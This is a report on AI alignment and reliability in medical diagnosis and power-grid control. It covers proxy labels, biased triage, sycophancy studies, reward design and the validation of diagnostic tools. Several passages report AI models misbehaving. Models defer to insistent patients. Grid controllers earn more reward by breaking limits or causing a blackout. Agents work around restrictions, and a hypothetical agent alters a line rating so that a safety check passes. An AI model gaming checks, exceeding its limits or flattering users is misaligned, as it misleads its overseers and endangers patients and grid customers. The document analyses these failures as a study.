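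Adelard says that AI components cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software, except in the simplest applications. It does not rule out using AI at nuclear sites. British law expects these sites to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and a component with a mediocre failure rate can still lower the total risk if it prevents more harm than it causes. By the same reasoning, software that misses 10% of cancers might be justified in a district with no radiologist, but hard to justify as a replacement in a hospital where two radiologists already read every scan.

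## What does it mean for these systems to pursue the right goal?

Software that misses 10% of cancers has the right goal but makes errors. The model that predicts health spending does so reliably, but spending is the wrong thing to predict. More training data usually reduces errors, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal and may make matters worse, since the system then follows that goal more closely.

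NERC, the North American grid reliability body, lists three alignment problems: specifying values, verifying alignment, and robustness. Specifying values means putting what people want into a form that software can pursue. Verifying alignment means checking that the system pursues it, and robustness means that it continues to do so under unfamiliar or hostile conditions. NERC had control rooms in mind, but all three problems also arise in diagnosis, and they take different forms for each kind of AI.

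| | Fixed predictive model | Controller trained by reinforcement learning | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying values | Developers choose what the model predicts and the score at which it raises a flag | Developers write a reward that has to cover everything operators care about | Developers train the model on human approval, and users add their own instructions |
| Verifying alignment | Compare the predictions with another measure of the real goal | Look for situations in which breaking a limit earns a higher reward | Change something irrelevant, such as the patient's opinion, and see whether the answer changes |
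| Robustness | The proxy may track the real goal less well in a new population | The policy may rely on something that is true only in the simulator | An insistent user may shift the answer |

A predictive model's goal is the easiest of the three to check, because anyone with access to the model's design can look up what it predicts. Its robustness problem is mostly distribution shift, which has more to do with reliability than with alignment. A language model's goal is the hardest to check because nobody has written it down in full.

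### Health costs in place of health needs

Like the hypothetical hospital, real health systems have ranked patients by expected spending. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to enroll other patients above the 55th percentile.

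The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the score that brought automatic enrollment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so software that predicted costs accurately was bound to underrate Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the lower costs, including trouble getting to a clinic, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

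To estimate the effect on enrollment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of automatic enrollments rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That simulation used the patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, the outcome a model learns to predict.

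| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black share of its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the Black share of the group that would get help, even though all three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. A hospital that compared only the models' accuracy might have considered them interchangeable. The doctors who made the final decisions had corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those they enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

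The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to replace the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and left everything else unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

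That figure describes how the revised model ranked people in existing records, not who received care afterward. A count of illnesses is also a proxy for need, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer diagnoses on record. The new label may still understate the needs of people who have the most trouble getting care.

### How likely must a disease be before anyone acts?

Even when a model predicts exactly the right thing, somebody must still make a value judgment about how probable a disease has to be before a doctor acts on it.

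Let *p* be the probability that a patient is sick. Let C_fp be the harm of a false positive, such as an unnecessary biopsy, and C_fn the harm of a false negative, such as a cancer that grows for another year. If the doctor acts, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × C_fp. If the doctor does nothing, it is *p* × C_fn. Acting is better when

*p* × C_fn > (1 − *p*) × C_fp,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

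If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If it is 10 times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. In the earlier example of testing 100,000 people, 8.3% of the people flagged were sick. A clinic that uses the ratio of 50 should therefore call back everyone who was flagged, while a clinic that uses the ratio of 10 should call back no one. The test is useless to the second clinic, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

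Developers who maximize only overall accuracy treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. This sets the threshold for acting at a 50% probability of disease, which few patients would accept for cancer. Any threshold implies a ratio between the two harms, so a clinic that acts at 5% is treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone there has thought about it.

All this requires the software's probabilities to match how often patients are actually sick. If 4% of the patients it rates at 2% are sick, a clinic that acts at a rating of 2% believes it is using a ratio of about 50 but is in effect using 24.

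In practice, the software's maker often sets the ratio by choosing the default threshold. The maker knows how many extra false alarms it takes to find one more cancer, but it has no special insight into how bad either error is for a patient. It may also worry more about lawsuits over missed cancers than about unnecessary biopsies, while a hospital that pays for the follow-up tests has the opposite incentive. Patients bear both harms, so it would be better for the body that runs a screening program to set the ratio with patients, publish it, and leave the maker to convert it into a threshold. Individual patients could still depart from it, since a healthy 50-year-old and a frail 85-year-old may reasonably disagree about whether finding a slow-growing cancer is worth a biopsy.

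Some thresholds don't reflect the harms at all. A rule that enrolls the top 3% of patients sets how many people get help, no matter how many need it.

### Agreeing with the patient

After a language model has learned from text, its developers usually train it further on human ratings, so that it produces more of the answers people prefer. Approval then becomes a proxy for helpfulness, which can lead to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025) explains sycophancy partly as helpfulness taken to an extreme, since a model that assumes the user is right will seem more helpful.

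In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested five models on facts the models already knew, to separate deference from ignorance. The models could match the generic and brand names of 50 drugs almost perfectly. The researchers then asked them for text that treated the two names as different drugs. For example, a model might be asked to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is acetaminophen. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied all 50 times. Llama3-70B refused most often, 21 times.

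The models improved when the prompt included permission to refuse and an instruction to recall the facts first. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. Further training on 300 examples raised GPT-4o mini's refusals on a new set of cancer drugs from 12% to 100%, but the retrained model complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests. Chen and colleagues consider this a reasonable balance because the model explained its refusals, though a patient whose sensible question is refused may disagree.

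These models are now old, and newer ones resist better. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases written as patients' own accounts. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on some other diagnosis for three turns, without adding any symptoms. When the patient's belief was wrong, the models adopted it as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations on average, and in 32.1% when it was a close alternative to the right answer. For close alternatives, the rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the free-tier models of the two most widely used chat assistants. When simulated patients claimed to have an invented disease, Gemma-3-27B accepted it half the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 2.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 never.

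Some of these changes could be defended, because people know their own bodies and histories, so a real patient's conviction may be weak evidence. But that doesn't justify accepting an invented disease, or explain why the leading diagnosis changed in an average of 65% of conversations where patients expressed only mild doubt and named no disease. Counting only agreement with the patient also understates the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close alternative, more often to some third disease than to the one the patient named. On cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam, both free-tier models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy under this pressure, so an exam score without pushback overstates how well they would do with a stubborn patient.

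The simulated patients used more medical jargon than most real ones do, and the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the rates in real conversations could be higher or lower. But the harm can be serious. Manoranjan and colleagues describe a man with leukemia whose chatbot reinforced his false belief that he had a rare complication. He refused the treatment his oncologist recommended until it was too late, and he died of the cancer.

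Patients may also press for something other than a diagnosis. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models on 600 five-turn dialogues in which patients, for example, demanded a medication or resisted getting care. Repeated pressure often moved the models toward unsafe agreement. Instructions against sycophancy helped several models but did not eliminate the problem. Patients sometimes correct real mistakes, so models should not be trained never to give way. A model should change its answer when it gets new evidence and keep it when a patient only repeats a claim.

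### The same symptoms in a different patient

A model's advice may also depend on who the patient is. Researchers test this by giving a model the same case several times and changing only the patient's background. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues in which nine language models assessed 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026), the models more often directed patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ toward urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients described as having high incomes. The symptoms did not justify these differences, and the models had no cost label that developers could replace.

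The size and direction of gender differences in urgency ratings depend heavily on the model. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 pairs of emergency cases from real hospital records, changing only the patient's gender and first name within each pair. Five models rated how urgently each patient needed care. Depending on the model, the two patients in a pair received different ratings in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 underrated the woman's urgency about 2.2 times as often as the man's, and Gemini-3-Flash did so 1.3 times as often. The other three models were close to even.

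Hiding the patient's name, gender and age cut Gemini-3-Flash's rate from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as the rate at which its rating changed when the researchers repeated the question. But doctors need to know a patient's age, and when the researchers put it back, DeepSeek-V3.1 again underrated women more often, by a factor of 1.25. Asking the models to reason step by step made their ratings agree less with human staff's ratings in all five cases.

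In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, the same researchers found no such bias in pain treatment (Young and Matthews, 2026). They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on patients of four races and both sexes. After correcting for multiple testing, they found no difference in any of 1,386 comparisons with a White man. They could rule out a difference of more than one point on a ten-point pain scale. Their evidence on opioids was less precise, and in a smaller study of four models they could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. The White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

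The pain and triage studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so both results may be right. A hospital can't use either to predict how its own system will behave. It has to test that system on its own task, starting with how often its answers change when nothing about the patient changes. Comparing the system with the hospital's own clinicians would also help, since people are biased too. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that models changed their treatment recommendations in response to gender and writing style more than clinicians did.

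Different treatment can also work in a disadvantaged patient's favor. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports that three models rated identical symptoms as more urgent when the patient had lower socioeconomic status, based on assumed differences in access to care. A doctor might defend this, since a patient who can't easily come back tomorrow may need to be seen today. But nobody had chosen this policy. It rarely appeared in the models' stated reasoning, and it persisted when the researchers instructed the models to avoid bias.

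### Writing a goal for a grid controller

Developers of grid controllers do write the goal down, as a formula. A typical reward is

reward = −(cost + λ × violation),

where the violation measures how far the grid is outside its limits, and the weight λ (lambda) sets how much each unit of violation counts. In *Optimizing Energy Management of Smart Grid using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the cost is lost energy, and the penalty covers overloaded equipment and voltages outside their limits.

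In the earlier example, two lines together carry 120 MW into a city, 20 MW more than the N-1 rule allows. The example shows how much depends on λ. Suppose power from plants near the city costs $30 more per megawatt-hour (MWh) than power from the far side of the lines. Obeying the rule then costs 20 × $30 = $600 an hour.

If λ is $20 per megawatt per hour, the penalty for breaking the rule is $400. Obeying costs $600, so the controller earns a higher reward by breaking the rule. If λ is $40, the penalty is $800, and the controller earns more by obeying. But on a hot afternoon, when the grid is under the most strain, local power may cost $50 more per megawatt-hour instead of $30. Obeying then costs $1,000, and the controller again earns more by breaking the rule. To make the controller always obey, λ has to exceed the largest possible saving per megawatt, and developers may not know what that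 is.

Setting λ extremely high also causes problems, because the controller learns from the total reward it collects. Suppose a simulated day has 100 steps, the controller typically loses 10 points at each step, and a blackout deducts 500 points and ends the day. Running the grid all day then scores −1,000, while causing a blackout at once scores about −500. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) warns of this risk and uses a mostly positive reward to avoid it. Many developers also add a large penalty for a collapse, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field. In the example, that penalty would have to exceed 1,000 points.

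Another option is to put the limits first, so that the controller gets credit for low cost only when it breaks no limit. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025) compares this with adding a penalty to the cost. The penalty gives the controller more information at each step, so it learns faster, but putting the limits first gives priority to staying within them. Even then, the controller has only learned to avoid violations, and making them impossible requires hard limits on its actions, outside the learned policy.

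How developers measure violations also matters. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated grid tasks, includes one in which a controller has to reduce energy losses while keeping voltages within a safe band. These aims conflict because, for the same power, a higher voltage means a lower current, and line losses rise with the square of the current. Raising the voltage by 5% cuts losses by about 9%, so the controller can reduce losses by running close to the upper limit. The task counts how many points on the network are outside the band, but not how far outside they are, so one dangerously high voltage counts as a smaller violation than two that are barely over the limit.

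### Who loses power first?

The most important penalty for customers is the value of lost load, the amount of money that planners assign to each megawatt-hour that customers want and don't get. Setting it too low has the same effect as a low λ. If it is $200 and the only spare generator costs $500 per MWh to run, a controller that minimizes total cost will disconnect customers and leave the generator idle. If it is $10,000, the controller will run the generator.

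The threshold formula from diagnosis also applies to load shedding. Suppose a storm is approaching the city, no local plant has power to spare, and the loss of either line would black out all 120 MW for four hours. Operators can prevent the blackout by disconnecting 20 MW for an hour, which means customers lose 20 MWh. If operators don't shed load and a line fails, customers lose 480 MWh. Shedding is worthwhile if the chance of a line failure in that hour is above 20/480, or about 4%. The value of lost load cancels out, but only if a megawatt-hour counts the same for everyone.

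A controller that minimizes the estimated cost of outages may still pursue the wrong goal. Suppose planners base that cost on what customers would pay to avoid an outage, and arrive at $10,000 per MWh for a rich district and $9,000 for a poor one. Over a summer, the controller has to disconnect 20 MW for an hour on ten occasions. It will disconnect the poor district every time, at a total estimated cost of $1.8 million. Alternating between the districts would raise the total to $1.9 million, so the poor district bears every outage for a saving of about 5%. This repeats the mistake of the health software by using money as a measure of need. What people can pay depends on their income, and a family that relies on a ventilator at home may be unable to pay much to keep it running.

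Even without different values, the shape of the penalty can determine who loses power. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of planning exercises for reinforcement learning, combines a fixed penalty for a shortage with one that grows with the square of the shortage. Suppose these penalties apply to each region separately. The squared part favors sharing the shortage, because 10 MW in each of two regions counts for 200 (10² + 10²), while 20 MW in one region counts for 400. The fixed part favors leaving one region with the whole shortage, because it then applies only once. A developer might adjust the balance between the two parts to make training work better, without realizing that this balance also determines how the shortage is shared.

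Restoring power after a blackout raises the same issue. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration* (2025) gives each load its own weight in the reward, so a controller gets more reward for reconnecting heavily weighted loads first. Few people would object to a high weight for a hospital, but a small difference in weight between two residential districts could leave the same district waiting longer after every storm.

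Automatic load shedding happens too quickly for anyone to discuss fairness, so utilities have to decide in advance who loses power first. One defensible rule would protect hospitals and people who depend on medical equipment, rotate outages among everyone else, and cap how often any district can lose power. Residents and regulators can read such a rule and check whether the utility followed it, which would be much harder if the priorities were weights inside a reward formula.

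### Agents with access to real systems

A language model that acts through tools usually gets its task and its limits in words. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's models sometimes worked around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact. In a hospital or a control room, the impact would depend on what the agent had access to. An agent that can edit patient records but has instructions not to is safe only as long as it follows them. Withholding edit access is safer, and the agent can still do any task that only requires reading the records.

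Reviewers also need to check how an agent completed a task. Suppose an operator asks an agent for a maintenance plan that passes the N-1 check. The agent could move the work to a quieter week, or it could raise a line's rating in the study file. Both plans would pass, but only the first would keep the grid safe if a line failed.

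## How well do diagnostic systems perform with real patients?

Diagnostic software can pass its makers' checks and still fail in use, like the maintenance plan with the altered line rating. A good result is stronger evidence the more closely the test resembled real care. The table lists five kinds of study, from least to most like real care.

| Kind of study | What researchers do | What it can show | What it can't show |
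|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Run the software on stored cases from the hospitals that supplied its training data | Whether it learned anything useful | Whether it works anywhere else |
| External validation | Run it on cases from places or times that played no part in building it | Whether it still works when patients and machines differ | How staff respond to its output, or, with stored cases, how it handles late or missing data |
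| Shadow mode | Run it on live data but hide the output from staff | How accurate it is day to day, and how many alerts it would raise | What staff would do about the alerts |
| Prospective study | Enroll patients as they arrive, under a plan written in advance, and check each result against a trusted standard | How accurate it is in the hands of ordinary staff | Whether patients end up better off, unless there is a comparison group |
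| Randomized trial | Let chance decide which patients or clinicians get the software | Whether using it changes what happens to patients | Rare harms, and results in other settings or with later versions |

Few products get as far as the last row, as Lunde's count of devices tested on patient outcomes suggests.

Many studies report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on where a clinic sets its alert threshold, so it is convenient for comparing models. But doctors act on the alerts, so hospitals also need to know the sensitivity and the share of alerts that are correct at the threshold they will use, as the review *Transforming sepsis management* points out.

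### Recognizing the hospital instead of the disease

Diagnostic software often does worse at a new hospital because the patients, the scanners and the reasons for ordering a test all differ, a problem called distribution shift. Some models make the problem worse by learning to recognize the hospital itself. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) examined 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but on only 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

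A model trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 was misleading, because the same model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The combined figure was higher because the model could distinguish the two hospitals. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of those without it. A program that scored every Mount Sinai image higher than every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, would have reached 0.861. A separate network that the researchers trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each.

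Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When the rates differed greatly, it did better on images from the training hospitals but no better in Indiana. Researchers call this shortcut learning, where a model relies on a cue that accompanies the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the AUC of 0.815 is uncertain, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, 0.885, is well below 0.931.

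Newer chest X-ray models still take shortcuts. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add one disease to a normal X-ray while leaving the rest of the image mostly unchanged. A model that recognizes each disease by its own signs should mainly change its score for the added disease, but all the models changed their scores for other diseases too. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for hernia. Even Ark+, the model least prone to this, raised its scores for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentiles when the researchers added a lung mass.

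Radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the edited images for most other diseases, so some of the higher scores for that condition were probably correct. That doesn't explain the changes for hernia. When Cooke and colleagues added edited images to a model's training data, its AUC on outside data improved for five of six diseases. But the retrained model tended to underrate a second disease when one was already present, and models trained on much larger collections of real images still did better on outside data.

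Tissue slides also carry traces of the hospital, partly because laboratories stain them differently. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 pathology models on images from 34 medical centers. Several models grouped the images more by center than by biology, though the review cautions that a model can detect which hospital a slide came from without using that information to make a diagnosis. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested whether models do use it by strengthening the link between hospital and diagnosis in the data. Most models became less accurate as the link grew, a sign that they were using the hospital as a shortcut, but CONCH and KEEP, which had learned from text as well as images, held up well on one breast cancer collection.

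A shortcut is especially harmful when it relies on signs of treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a model that relies on drains to detect the condition finds patients who are already being treated and may miss those who still need treatment. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues found patterns consistent with this in MedCLIP, a medical image model (*Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, 2026). *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that a general-purpose model responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads when classifying chest X-rays as normal or abnormal.

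### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

The best-known sepsis model had a similar flaw. Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical record software to many US hospitals, released the model in 2018 to score each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had adequately tested it.

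*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The scores reached the alert threshold in 18% of hospitalizations, but the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of only 33%. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case.

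Doctors already knew about many of those cases. The patients an alert could have helped most were those with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, and the model flagged only 183 of them, or one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis and its onset. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognize as sepsis, and when. A retrospective test that used the same definitions could not have revealed the problem.

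In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients' records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems that had adjusted the model this way. For each system, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

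| Health system | Score that catches 60% of cases | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded from the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 20.0% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. The comparison was fair because the old model ran in shadow mode on the same patients. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the sites still differed widely. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis present on arrival than sepsis that develops in the hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan.

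Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count was not yet available. They also excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. If those patients are counted as misses, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

The alert burden remains heavy. The figures in the table count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When each score is counted separately, staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours.

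The new model's live alerts could also have inflated its measured accuracy. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis. Running both models in shadow mode would have avoided this, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests the effect was small.

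Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the second version saves lives. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

### Screening eyes without a specialist

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested the retinal screening software LumineticsCore, then called IDx-DR, in a prospective study before it went on sale (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, 2018). They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. None had previously been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. After four hours of training, clinic staff photographed the participants' eyes. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images and a separate scan of the retina, which specialists graded without using the software.

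Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software found 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% the researchers had set in advance. The FDA authorized the software that year.

An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues expected the drop because the specialists in the trial had better images than the software, whereas both had used the same images in the laboratory. The clinic staff were also less skilled photographers, and enrolling patients as they came removed some of the selection that makes laboratory results look better.

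Another 73 people completed the procedures, but the software's results for them couldn't be compared with the specialists' grading. For 40 of them, the grading was incomplete. If the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The software couldn't read the images of the other 33, and 10 of those people had the disease. A clinic will miss such patients if it treats "no result" as "no disease" instead of referring everyone with unreadable images to a specialist.

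Results from later studies vary widely. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, sensitivity and specificity both fell when the researchers counted missing and unreadable images. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* cites a Dutch evaluation that found a sensitivity of 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another. A sensitivity figure therefore means little without the definition of disease used to calculate it.

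The accuracy of other retinal products also varies. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* found a sensitivity of 90.9% and a specificity of 99.7% among ordinary outpatients in Liberia. Software at an Indian public clinic had a sensitivity of 78.9% for disease that needs a referral, but only 26.5% for swelling at the center of the retina, which can threaten sight, according to *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*.

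The software may help most by getting more people tested. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye exams as often as doctors recommend. If 100 people have diabetic eye disease, a perfect exam that half of them skip would find 50 cases, while software that everyone uses would find about 87. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that a randomized trial called ACCESS raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%.

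Finding the disease protects sight only if the patient then gets treatment. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* describes a US program in which 35.5% of patients attended follow-up within three months of AI-assisted screening, versus 12% of a comparison group. The difference is large, but the groups were not randomized, and most patients in both did not attend. Most studies of retinal AI measure only accuracy, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, so there is much less evidence about how many people keep their sight.

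### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening has stronger evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the AI group, software assigned each exam to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group.

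| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive cancers between screenings | 75 | 89 |
| Larger or more advanced tumors (stage T2 or above) between screenings | 38 | 48 |

Radiologists with AI found a statistically significantly larger share of the cancers, with less reading work and no more false alarms. But the main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

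Interval cancers matter more than sensitivity because a screening program can raise its sensitivity without preventing any of them. In this trial, sensitivity was the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that were found at screening. The published rates imply about 340 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, compared with about 260 and 93 in the other group. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 79%, so most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening.

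Some of those extra cancers would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused symptoms, and treating them does only harm. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity. An interval cancer, by contrast, is one that became apparent before screening caught it.

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly met that standard. The trial therefore supports using AI to reduce radiologists' work without a large loss of safety, but it doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

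The trial also provides no direct evidence about software that clears women by itself, such as Vara's, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The software both sorted the exams and helped with detection, so the results can't show how much each contributed. Many clinics outside Sweden use only one radiologist per exam, and the benefit there could be larger or smaller. The analysis didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, which would require many more women or more years of follow-up. If the AI group has fewer cancers in later screening rounds, radiologists probably found some of the extra cancers earlier than they would have without AI.

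### Language models in exams and in clinics

Language models do very well on medical exams, but a high score doesn't always reflect medical reasoning. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models on 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the accompanying image. With the images removed, most of the models still scored well above the roughly 20% expected from guessing, perhaps because they had memorized questions or learned which answers are common. GPT-4o had the lowest score, 3.4%, because it frequently refused to answer, which was the safest response.

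Written cases are closer to real care, but someone has already asked the patient the right questions and recorded the answers. In a clinic, the notes may lack a temperature or a crucial symptom, and a system's good advice helps only if the clinician follows it.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested a language model under these conditions at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. The tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check the medical record as the clinician filled it in. It showed green for no concern, yellow for optional advice and red for a serious problem that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

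The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and about half of the clinicians had the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that was not statistically significant.

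Staff of Penda and OpenAI, the maker of GPT-4o, ran the study. The reviewers judged care from the written record, and the tool also prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes alone. Treatment errors fell by 13% in the physicians' ratings and by 22% in GPT-4.1's, so studies that use a language model as the only judge may overstate the benefit of language models.

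In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to emergency care, or a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the group without it.

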